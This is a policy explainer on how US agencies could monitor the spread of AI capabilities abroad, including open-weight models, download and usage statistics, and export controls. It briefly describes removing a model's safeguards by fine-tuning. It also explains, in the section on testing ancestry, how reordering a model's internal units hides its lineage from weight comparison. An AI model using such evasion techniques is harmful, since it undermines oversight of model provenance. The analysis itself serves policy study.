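# Which Government Body Should Monitor the Spread of General-Purpose AI Capabilities Abroad, Including Open-Weight Releases

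## The question and the agencies involved

A general-purpose AI model is software that can do many kinds of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants, are the most familiar kind. American and Chinese companies make most of the strongest models, but people in other countries download them, pay to use them, copy them, or build equally good ones. Governments have reason to track who has acquired these capabilities, since they can also help an attacker find flaws in a power company's software.

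No US agency is responsible for tracking the spread of general-purpose AI capabilities abroad, though several see part of it. Three are in the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications, proposed in 2024 that the government monitor open models. Outside Commerce, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies, and the Energy Department, the Pentagon and several White House offices have smaller roles. There is disagreement over whether a single agency should lead and, if so, which one.

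Some of the agencies' names have just changed. On 29 September, the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. The new term covers the same technologies, and agencies need not revise earlier regulations or presidential actions, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The Pentagon's chief AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). BIS, NTIA and ODNI had no "AI" in their names to replace. The documents that give CAISI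 its duties all predate the change, so the older acronym is easier to follow.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

The core of a model is its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. If a model is closed, its developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests to them. The developer can then log requests, refuse some of them and cut a customer off. An open-weight model is one whose weights are on the internet for anyone to download, run and modify. Openness is a matter of degree, since a developer may publish the weights but not the training data.

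In June 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced the American company Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off public access, and the Commerce Department withdrew the controls by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Anthropic could cut off access because the models were closed, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do so once others have downloaded the weights.

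NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains why open-weight models are hard to control after release. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete a file, but people who already have a copy can still share it elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no central party controls. Users can also fine-tune a model (train it a little further on new data) with a small fraction of the skill and computing power that the original training took. Some users remove the developer's safeguards this way and then redistribute the modified model.

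Users can also self-host a model, which means running the downloaded weights on their own or rented machines. A hospital may choose an open-weight model so that patient records never reach the developer, but self-hosting also prevents the developer from seeing what users are doing. NTIA noted, however, that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, so a takedown request has a better chance against them than against a small model on a laptop.

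### Availability, adoption and reproduction

The word "diffusion" can refer to a capability's availability (who could get it), adoption (who uses it) or reproduction (who can build it). Arguments about monitoring go wrong when people confuse these meanings.

When a lab posts a strong open-weight model, it becomes available almost worldwide within hours, limited mainly by who has the hardware to run it. Adoption may come much later or not at all. Thousands of firms in a country may also adopt a model even though none of them could build its successor. A lab that can train an equally capable model, however, keeps that ability even if every download site closes.

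The three also leave different evidence. Anyone can check availability by looking at a website. Reproduction depends on what happens inside foreign laboratories, on their chips, staff and training runs. Adoption lies somewhere in between and is harder to measure than it looks. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) discusses a congressional report of November 2026 that drew on data from OpenRouter, an American service that passes users' requests on to many different models. In August 2026, 60 percent of the American traffic there, counted in tokens (the fragments of text that models process), went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The report warned that such figures could "drastically understate" use, because a company that runs the weights on private machines leaves no billing record with a service like OpenRouter. Use in third countries will be even harder to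 count than use by American firms, which Congress can write to and invite to briefings.

A capability can cross a border by these channels:

- Anyone with a connection and enough storage can download published weights, from a hosting site or from another user.
- A company can adapt somebody else's weights and sell the result under a new name, as Anysphere, the American firm behind the coding tool Cursor, did with Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot.
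- Customers abroad can pay for access to a closed model that stays on servers elsewhere.
- A rival lab can collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation.
- Exporters, or smugglers, can ship the advanced chips on which a foreign lab trains and runs models of its own.
- Thieves can copy the weights of a closed model from its developer's machines.

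Companies that sell access to a model keep records, which a government can at least request. A hosting site counts downloads of open model weights, but copies made from those downloads aren't recorded anywhere. A single monitoring body would therefore need very different kinds of access to track all the ways capabilities spread.

### The 2024 proposal to monitor

NTIA's report was required by Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to consult the public on models with widely available weights and to report its recommendations. NTIA received 332 comments, held two public events and published the report in July 2024. It considered three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the field while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness.

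NTIA chose monitoring, finding that the evidence at the time did not justify restrictions but did not rule them out for the future. It assessed marginal risk, meaning the danger that open models add to what closed models and older technologies already pose. It also argued that an early ban on releases would cut off much of the evidence the government needed to judge them.

NTIA's *Recommendations* sets out the practical steps of the proposal under the headings collect, evaluate and act. Collecting meant testing and auditing models, paying for outside research and tracking how people use models downstream. It covered closed models as much as open ones, because the abilities of today's best closed model are a fair guide to what an open model will do later. NTIA wanted the closed models audited by government or independent auditors, and wanted the audits to be compulsory where the law allowed.

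Evaluating meant comparing the evidence with limits that officials had set in advance. For each risk on its list, the government would keep one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses. An appendix, the "Monitoring Template", gives an example. In a hypothetical case, the risk might be automated cyberattack, and the indicator might be the share of known software flaws that the best closed model can exploit unaided. The threshold would be some percentage of those flaws, and one response might be a campaign to patch them before an open model can exploit them too.

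The report calls this catching-up period the "policymaking runway", meaning the time between a capability's arrival in the leading closed models and its arrival in open-weight ones. The whole scheme depends on this period. Once a capability is in an open-weight model, it may be impossible to remove from circulation, so a restriction is mostly effective before release. NTIA conceded that, unless research and monitoring improved, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after somebody had built or released the model.

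Deciding which models to watch takes more than measuring their size. Executive Order 14110 included size in its definition, which covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights). But NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion, on a number of tests. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. NTIA therefore wanted officials to consider other factors too, including how many people and organizations use a model, which would make adoption part of the definition of what to watch.

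Acting could mean anything from licensing models before release to measures that don't restrict the weights, such as tighter control of the physical materials needed to make a weapon. NTIA did not work through the legal authority for any of these measures. It said the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them well. Nearly every recommendation assigns the work simply to "the federal government". NTIA mentioned the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, as a tester of leading models, but did not choose an agency to do the monitoring. It asked agencies to cooperate because the effects of these models "do not fit neatly in any one category".

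The proposal lost its backing within months, when President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on taking office in January 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gave NTIA the different task of bringing people together to get more small and medium-sized businesses using open models. The plan describes the choice between open and closed release as "fundamentally up to the developer".

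Thresholds returned in a narrower form in June 2026, when Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before wider release. Models qualify based on classified tests of cyber ability. The July edition of Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a law-firm digest, notes that the order expressly authorizes no mandatory licensing. The scheme can identify a dangerous model before release if the developer cooperates, but it has no effect on a foreign lab that posts its weights without submitting the model for review.

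### Who has orders to watch what

The White House plan of July 2025 comes closest to dividing the work among agencies, though it spreads the relevant tasks over three chapters. It gives the broadest task to CAISI, which is to lead evaluations of the security flaws and "malign foreign influence" that adversaries' AI systems may bring into the American economy, including critical infrastructure. Those evaluations should cover the capabilities of US and adversary systems, "the adoption of foreign AI systems, and the state of international AI competition". The Commerce Department had described much the same role when it renamed the center in June 2025. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations, and assessments of how adversary technologies "are being adopted and used"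 as parts of that role.

Another chapter of the plan covers secret collection. The intelligence agencies are to prioritize gathering and sharing "intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that could matter for national security, in collaboration with the Energy Department, CAISI and two White House bodies, the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Many items in the plan open with the words "Led by" and the name of an agency, but this one does not, so none of the five parties is accountable for the work.

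Two documents from June 2026 added to the list of agencies involved. Under Executive Order 14409, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency run the tests for the pre-release scheme, in consultation with the White House. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* that NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on national security, told the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the leading AI companies and directed agencies to guard the companies' models and data centers from foreign adversaries.

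| Who | Told to watch | Document | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The federal government" | Open models' capabilities, their lag behind closed ones, indicators of risk | NTIA report, July 2024 | No; a recommendation under an order since rescinded |
| CAISI | Capabilities, hidden flaws and adoption of foreign AI systems | Commerce statement, June 2025; White House plan, July 2025 | Assigned by its department; the plan is nonbinding and developers cooperate by agreement |
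| Intelligence agencies, Energy Department, CAISI, National Security Council, Office of Science and Technology Policy | Foreign frontier AI projects | White House plan | No |
| Defense Department with ODNI | Comparative adoption of AI tools by the US, its competitors and adversaries' security establishments | White House plan | No |
| Commerce Department with intelligence officials | Countries where advanced AI chips may go astray | White House plan | No, though the chip controls themselves bind exporters |
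| Homeland Security with CAISI and the National Cyber Director | AI security threats to US critical infrastructure | White House plan | No |
| Treasury, National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Cyber abilities of new models before release | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | On the agencies; voluntary for developers |
| FBI, ODNI and other security agencies | Contacts with AI companies; threats to their models and data centers | NSPM-11, June 2026 | On the agencies |

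"No" in the last column means only that the plan created no legal duty, not that an agency may ignore the White House. McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) calls the plan's contents nonbinding policy goals. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, wrote on the day of release that the plan's value would depend on later orders and on what agencies did with it.

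There is little public evidence of follow-through on the monitoring tasks. Officials expected to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). At about the halfway mark, Edwards (2026), in *White House AI Action Plan*, found that the major follow-on actions were in procurement, regulation, standards and agencies' own AI strategies. A year after the plan, the August 2026 edition of Mondaq's *AI* (2026) led with GOLD EAGLE, a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and more than $5 billion for AI in scientific research, neither of which is a count of who holds which models.

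According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), CAISI has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The intelligence agencies may have done a good deal of work in secret, but outsiders cannot tell.

Even if every agency fully carried out its assignment, a large gap would remain. CAISI's assignment on adoption stems from concern about foreign systems in the American economy. The intelligence task covers foreign frontier projects, and therefore the reproduction of capabilities, but not the far more numerous people who only download and adapt models. The Defense Department and ODNI assess adoption abroad, but with a focus on national security establishments. Chip monitoring tracks only an input to AI development. No agency has a clear duty to track the adoption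 of a Chinese or American open-weight model by, say, Indonesian banks or Brazilian ministries, or the models people derive from it there, or to measure the lag between closed and open models each year.

The phrase "the state of international AI competition" comes closest to covering this subject, and a determined CAISI director could interpret it to cover all of it. But the phrase is half a sentence in a nonbinding plan, and CAISI, which would have to do the work, receives $10 million a year. The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in October 2026, has a coordinating role that might eventually include this monitoring. Classified instructions may also cover some of what the public documents leave out.

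### Four jobs

Monitoring is too broad to assign to an agency as a single task. NTIA's division into collecting, evaluating and acting is a start, but evaluating combines testing and warning, which call for different people. A more useful division has four jobs: collecting, testing, warning and acting.

Collecting means finding out where models, chips and skills have gone. Some of this is clerical work on public websites. Some requires private records that a company may not volunteer, and some requires a source inside a foreign laboratory.

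Testing means finding out what a model can do once somebody has it. The work is technical and slow to set up. CAISI and the company Scale AI created DualChem, the test that FedScoop describes, in partnership. Experts wrote its 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. Scale kept the questions private because models trained on a widely available test score better than they should. It ran roughly 30 leading models through the set, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. These scores don't show who has a copy of a model, and a team that is very good at producing them may know nothing about how models are used abroad.

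Warning is the job that existing mandates cover least. Someone has to consider test scores, download figures and intelligence reports together, judge whether they are cause for concern, and tell an official who has the power to respond while there is still time. This requires an established relationship with senior officials and a willingness to be wrong. Under NTIA's scheme, a threshold would have helped by defining in advance what counts as alarming, but someone would still have had to notice that a model had crossed it and report it.

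Acting means using legal or practical power in response to a warning. The export-control agency has some of that power over goods and technology leaving the country. Congress could create more, for instance by requiring hosting sites to withhold certain weights, an option NTIA mentioned. Other responses would come from outside any AI office. If the danger is a weapon that needs a particular chemical, the useful step may be to control the chemical, and the regulators who could do that don't collect data on models or test them.

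## What public data show about where open models are used

Data collection can begin with public sources. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, shows how many times each model has been downloaded and which other models people have made from it. OpenRouter ranks the models its customers use. Companies announce which models they have adopted, and investors estimate adoption elsewhere. A few analysts could gather all of this without new legal powers.

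Most of these figures sort models by where the developer is based, so a monitor can't use them to tell which countries the users are in. If Chinese models account for 41 percent of downloads, the people downloading them could be in Ohio, Jakarta or Shanghai. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), explains that better figures are hard to get because users can host the models themselves, so no central source records all of the use.

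### Downloads

Hugging Face's download total for a model counts requests for its files, not the number of people using it. Someone who puts the same model on three machines may add three downloads, and software that fetches a fresh copy whenever it starts can add thousands. The total can also greatly understate use, because a cloud company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers.

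The most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was Tarsier2-Recap-7b, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress. It is a small model from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that writes captions for videos, and it is unlikely to be the most widely used AI model in the world. A few organizations may have been processing large video collections with software that downloaded the model's files repeatedly, but the public total isn't enough to confirm this.

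Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family. It overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025, and its cumulative total had passed one billion by August 2026, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). A chart in the Stanford brief shows every major family below 400 million in October 2025. Either Qwen's total grew to at least two and a half times its size in ten months or the two sources count different things. The total also counts every download equally, although Qwen models range from 3 billion parameters or fewer to 480 billion.

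Percentages are even easier to misread. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8 percent. The congressional report of November 2026 puts the Chinese share over the preceding year at 41 percent, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post on the report's findings.

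We can conclude that the Chinese share more than doubled, from 17.1 to 41 percent, only if both figures have the same denominator. In the Stanford data, China and the United States together make up only a third of downloads. The rest belong to developers elsewhere and, presumably, to uploaders whose country is unrecorded. An analyst who counted only downloads of Chinese and American models would get a Chinese share of 52 percent from the same data.

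### Derivative models

A derivative model is made by adapting another model's weights. People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can state which model they started from, and analysts use these statements to build family trees. Luong reports that Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives at the end of 2025, the most of any family on the site. The Takshashila Institution puts the number at over 200,000 by August 2026.

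Luong's count includes fine-tuned versions, versions fine-tuned from those, merges of several models, and quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely so that they fit on smaller machines. A quantized copy may take an afternoon to make and adds no new ability, yet it counts as much as a model that a laboratory spent months adapting to a new language. Still, an upload, unlike a download, shows that somebody has at least worked on the weights.

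Meinhardt and colleagues report that derivatives of Chinese models made up 63 percent of all new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025. They also reproduce a page from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. CAISI found more derivatives of Alibaba's models on Hugging Face than of Google's, Meta's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's combined. The page also charts OpenRouter requests for selected models in the weeks after their release. CAISI, a US agency, has therefore already compiled some of these statistics at least once, as part of a study of one company's models.

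Even the number of open models depends on how a tracker defines a separate model. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Luong finds that the number of Chinese open models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, and the number of American ones from 213 to 622. In July 2025, China's State Council Information Office claimed that China had 1,509 open models and had overtaken the United States. Luong warns that some trackers count fine-tuned variants as new models, which inflates the totals of countries whose developers fine-tune a lot.

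A model's nationality can also be unclear. Many Chinese labs began by building on Meta's Llama, so an early Chinese model could be based on American weights. DeepSeek later made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from one of Alibaba's models, and an analyst could reasonably credit it to either company. Private derivatives aren't counted, because the companies that make them have no reason to upload them.

### Traffic through OpenRouter

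Chinese open models rose from about 1 percent to 30 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in a single year. These figures cover only OpenRouter, but they are often reported as shares of the world's AI use, as in ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025).

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. Three of its five authors worked at OpenRouter and two at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. For each request, OpenRouter logs the model, the time and the number of tokens. The researchers did not see what users wrote, so they could not distinguish harmless uses, such as homework, from harmful ones, such as breaking into a bank.

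Chinese open-weight models accounted for as little as 1.2 percent of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. Their average over the year was 13 percent, slightly below the 13.7 percent for open-weight models from the rest of the world. The popular claim therefore compares one of the lowest weeks with the highest ones. Open-weight models from all countries accounted for about a third of tokens by late 2025, so "about 30 percent" can mean either the Chinese peak or the total for all open models.

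OpenRouter seems less representative of how people use language models than Aubakirova and colleagues suggest when they call it a "representative lens." It suits developers who want to compare prices and switch between models. A company that has settled on OpenAI can buy from OpenAI directly, and people who use the ChatGPT app don't need OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues were also struck by how much of the open-model traffic was creative roleplay. All of this probably makes open models look more popular than they are. But OpenRouter also misses all self-hosted use, which makes open models look less popular, and nobody knows which error is larger.

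A model's share of tokens also differs from its share of users or revenue. The token counts include reasoning tokens, the intermediate text that some models produce before they answer, so a model that produces more of this text gets a larger share for the same work. Prices matter even more. Uren notes that the congressional report found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If open models handled 60 percent of the tokens and closed models cost ten times as much per token, open models would earn about 13 percent of the revenue.

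Of the usual public sources, OpenRouter has the best information about where customers are, but it is rough. The study assigns each account to a country by its billing location, so if a multinational pays from its New York office, requests from its engineers in Bangalore count as American. More than half of the service's usage in 2025 came from outside the United States, so the company could tell a monitor a good deal about the use of hosted models in other countries, at least among its own customers.

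Whether DeepSeek or Qwen appears more widely used depends on the indicator. DeepSeek's models processed 14.37 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025, compared with 5.59 trillion for Qwen's, but by then Qwen was the most downloaded family on Hugging Face. A likely reason is that many Qwen models are small enough to run on modest hardware that people own, while DeepSeek's main models are so large that most users rent access to them.

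The congressional report's 60 percent for August 2026 covers only American traffic and includes open-weight models from any country. If Chinese models made up most of that 60 percent, as Uren seems to mean, they had between 30 and 60 percent of American use on the service. In October 2026 the three most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, but the ranking doesn't show what share of total use they had.

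| Figure | What it is a share of | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% on average, nearly 30% at peak | All tokens on OpenRouter, worldwide; Chinese open-weight models | November 2024 to November 2025 | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| About half | Open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, worldwide; Chinese models | Same year | Calculated from the averages in the same study |
| 60% | American traffic on OpenRouter; open-weight models of any nationality | August 2026 | Uren |
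| 17.1% | All Hugging Face downloads; Chinese developers | August 2024 to August 2025 | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| 41% | Downloads from "the leading open-model repository"; Chinese models | Year before the November 2026 report | Bot Mutiny |
| 63% | New derivatives on Hugging Face; Chinese models | September 2025 | Meinhardt and colleagues |

### Announcements, estimates and surveys

Public announcements identify some users by name. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that the company preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for its customer service chatbot because it was "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya had already said that his company was moving work to Moonshot's Kimi K2. By July 2026, the named companies also included DoorDash, the start-up Lindy and Siemens,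 according to Fortune's *Businesses turn to cheaper Chinese AI models* (2026). Siemens, a German company, is the only one of these based outside the United States, and it was still experimenting.

An executive's remark rarely shows how much a company uses a model. DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang wrote on X that the company was handing lower-level AI work to Kimi K2.6, according to Quartz (2026). The company later told Congress about 25 families of Chinese models.

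Whether companies publicize their use of a model also depends on whether it makes them look good. Chesky made his remark when choosing a cheap Chinese model sounded shrewd. The Straits Times reports that the Trump administration is now considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites, in the hope of discouraging it. Companies that expect public criticism will probably volunteer less information. The rule would replace some of what is lost, but only for US companies.

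Nobody has counted how many American start-ups use Chinese models, so the available figures are estimates. Luong cites a rough estimate by a partner at Andreessen Horowitz that 80 percent of American start-ups build on Chinese base models. The newsletter Memorandum attributes a narrower claim to Martin Casado, a partner at the same firm. In that claim, the 80 percent covers only start-ups that pitch to investors with open-weight models in their products. If a quarter of start-ups did so, the narrower claim would mean that a fifth of all start-ups used Chinese models. A newsletter is a weaker source than a congressional commission's paper, but the narrower claim is more plausible because an investor would have seen those pitches and could not have known which models most American start-ups use.

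A reliable survey would start from a random sample of firms. A university could run one in Jakarta as easily as in Chicago, so surveys are one of the few ways to measure adoption abroad without access to anyone's servers. But respondents can report only what they know. An engineer who writes code with Composer 2, which Anysphere built for Cursor on top of a Chinese model, might sincerely answer that her company uses no Chinese AI.

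### How Composer 2's origin came out

Anysphere released Composer 2 in March 2026. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company said the model performed comparably to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. The company disclosed only later that it had started from Kimi. According to Bot Mutiny, the congressional report says that Kimi's role became public after an independent developer identified it as the underlying model.

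By 29 April, two House committees had written to Anysphere's chief executive to ask why the company had chosen a Chinese model and what contact it had had with the supplier. Their final report describes Composer 2 as built on a Moonshot base model, citing Anysphere's own technical report and press coverage. On this point, seven months of investigation confirmed what an outsider had already found. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* identifies the base model as Kimi K2.5 and reports that Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk".

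Ordinary statistics would have missed the connection between Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5. Anysphere kept its modified weights private, so Hugging Face had no derivative to list. If Anysphere downloaded Kimi K2.5 from the site, that was one download among many. Aubakirova and colleagues classify a model by where its developer is based and whether its weights are public, so they would count programmers' use of Composer 2 abroad as use of a closed American model, even though it descends from a Chinese open-weight one.

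The discovery also depended on Cursor's popularity with programmers, who are most likely to notice something odd about a model and know how to investigate it. A regional bank's customers may never look that closely at its chatbot.

### Testing a model's ancestry

A monitor could look systematically for hidden ancestry. This is simplest when the tester has both sets of weights. Training normally starts from random numbers, so the weights of two models trained separately by different labs will not match position by position, even if the models have the same design. Fine-tuning changes the starting weights only a little, so if a supposedly new model's weights closely track those of an older one, the new model almost certainly descends from it. A shared vocabulary of tokens and identical layer sizes are weaker clues, because developers copy each other's designs.

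A developer who wants to hide the link between two models can reorder the internal units of one of them. Many of these units are interchangeable, so if the developer adjusts the connections to match, the model's answers stay the same, but comparing the two models' weights position by position would no longer reveal the link. A better test measures properties that reordering doesn't change, or first works out which units correspond.

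An outsider can examine only the answers of a closed product such as Composer 2. To test whether it was built on a particular model, the outsider can send the same prompts to the product, the suspected parent model and a group of unrelated models, and check whether the product's answers match the suspected parent's more often than chance and common training data would explain. Unusual word choices and shared mistakes are more revealing than correct answers, which any good model is likely to give. Before releasing a model, a developer can also train it to give a peculiar answer to a secret prompt. If someone else's product gives the same answer, the developer has good evidence that it was built on its model, though later fine-tuning can remove the behavior.

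Distillation can make these tests unreliable. If a lab trains its own model on Kimi's answers, the new model may answer like Kimi without containing any of its weights. Training on ordinary web text can have a similar effect, because that text now includes a lot of chatbot output. The difference might not matter to a monitor tracking only the spread of an ability, but it would matter to an official enforcing a license or a ban.

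Error rates matter most when a test covers many models. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 models, 1,000 of which secretly descend from a particular parent. A test that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would produce 900 correct matches and 990 false ones. More than half of the matches would be wrong, even though the test sounds accurate. Investigators could use the results to choose which models to examine further, but not to identify which companies or countries were running them.

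### What the House committees learned from three companies

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China opened the inquiry behind the congressional report in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, and extended it to DoorDash in July. The committees asked the companies for documents, written answers and briefings, and reviewed records of the companies' internal evaluations. They also received classified briefings and held closed-door meetings with agencies, industry and academics. The two Republican chairmen published the results on 20 November.

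In its answers, Airbnb disclosed much more than its chief executive had a year earlier. The company runs customized Qwen models on a US-based provider's servers. Bot Mutiny reports that one of them is part of an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and that a fine-tuned model summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Because Airbnb adapted the models and runs them with a provider of its choice, little or none of this usage would show up in Alibaba's sales or on OpenRouter.

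At DoorDash, according to Bot Mutiny, engineers had obtained or tested models made by six or more Chinese labs. The company had approved 25 families of Chinese models and put them to use, spending at least $5,000 on running each one. That minimum is low for a company of its size, and all 25 together could have cost as little as $125,000, so the number shows variety more than dependence. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* gives the number of families only as several. DoorDash also said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, although it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

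Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. This may be the inquiry's most useful finding for anyone designing a monitoring system. Investigators often trace foreign technology through contracts, invoices and customs records, but a company can build a Chinese open-weight model into its main product without creating any of these. The committees' first finding is that much of the use is hard to track.

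The inquiry can't show how common such use is, because the committees chose companies already known to use Chinese models: Airbnb through Chesky's remarks, DoorDash through a co-founder's post, and Anysphere through the discovery about Composer 2. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) calls the three "illustrative, not exhaustive". The report is also advocacy, and was announced with the headline that China is trying to get American companies "addicted". Uren found its discussion of security risks "a bit handwavy". The companies' figures are more reliable than the chairmen's conclusions about them, because the companies had little reason to exaggerate their use of Chinese AI to a hostile committee.

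All three companies are American, and the inquiry studied use inside the United States. The foreword does mention a case from South Korea, where an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports cited by the chairmen, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Investigators can sometimes identify a model after a crime, but ordinary commercial use in Seoul would leave no such public record.

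### Who controls the data

A monitor that relied on public data would depend on two private companies. Hugging Face decides what counts as a download, and OpenRouter decides what to log and how to categorize it. OpenRouter added detailed labels for the purpose of requests only in mid-2025, so Aubakirova and colleagues could not say how people's uses had changed over the full year. Neither company has promised governments that it will keep its statistics comparable. If either changed its method, officials might mistake the effect for a real change in how models are used.

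Chinese policy can also affect usage figures. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and the House Homeland Security Committee describes the release of open weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. Luong documents subsidies for electricity and computing but leaves open whether China prefers openness or has adapted to a shortage of advanced chips. Meinhardt and colleagues think that government support was a substantial but not the only reason for the models' success, and that the support may not last. Free models that work well would spread without any state plan, so a monitor can't infer Beijing's intentions from a rising download count alone.

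License terms appear to be changing. Some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to sign separate agreements with the developer, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, and investigators could look for those contracts. The committee also cites reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's strongest models. A restriction on new releases would slow the growth in downloads but leave earlier copies in use, so a monitor watching Hugging Face might report a decline in Chinese influence even though companies abroad were still using the same models.

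## The case for the export-control agency

A monitor can't learn much from public data about who holds a model in another country. BIS has private records on foreign buyers, because American companies must apply to it before they send certain goods and technology abroad. It also has enforcement powers and a procedure for studying what foreigners can already get from other suppliers. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that BIS was now "a frontline agency in the U.S.-China technology competition".

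Congress did not design these tools for software that anyone can download, so the case for BIS depends on how far they stretch.

### Powers and records

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the president to regulate exports of technology and other items, as well as some high-risk activities of Americans, and directs him to act mainly through the Commerce Department. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, describes Commerce's main powers. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and can require a license to send one abroad, move it between foreign countries, or transfer it to someone else within the same foreign country. It also investigates violations and enforces the rules.

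BIS does this work under the Export Administration Regulations, under which a company can make an export even if nothing leaves the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague at the next desk, BIS can treat this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country.

BIS has export records and overseas inspectors, and CAISI has neither. Every license applicant tells BIS what the item is, who wants it and what the buyer plans to do with it. BIS can compare applications with the declarations that exporters file when goods ship. It also stations export control officers abroad, who visit buyers to check that the goods are where they should be.

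The records are most useful for tracking reproduction, since a foreign lab needs advanced chips to train a model. BIS can also attach conditions to a license. In January 2026, Commerce began reviewing exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not top-of-the-line AI chip, on a case-by-case basis. According to the National Law Review, the exports require nine certifications, and cloud companies that receive the chips must promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on them. BIS could list the companies that make this promise and act against any that break it. The condition had little effect at first because, according to Feith, China had not received any H200s as of April.

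### Why published weights fall outside the rules

BIS loses most of these powers over a model when its developer publishes the weights. The regulations exclude most unclassified technology and software that is available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, and posting a file on a public website is enough to qualify. BIS can't require a license for published material or make anyone record who receives it. Without this exclusion, scientists might need a license to publish a paper, since foreigners would read it.

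The exclusion depends on how widely the developer shares a file, whatever the file contains. A company may need a license to email controlled weights to one customer in Dubai, but it doesn't need one to post the same weights publicly.

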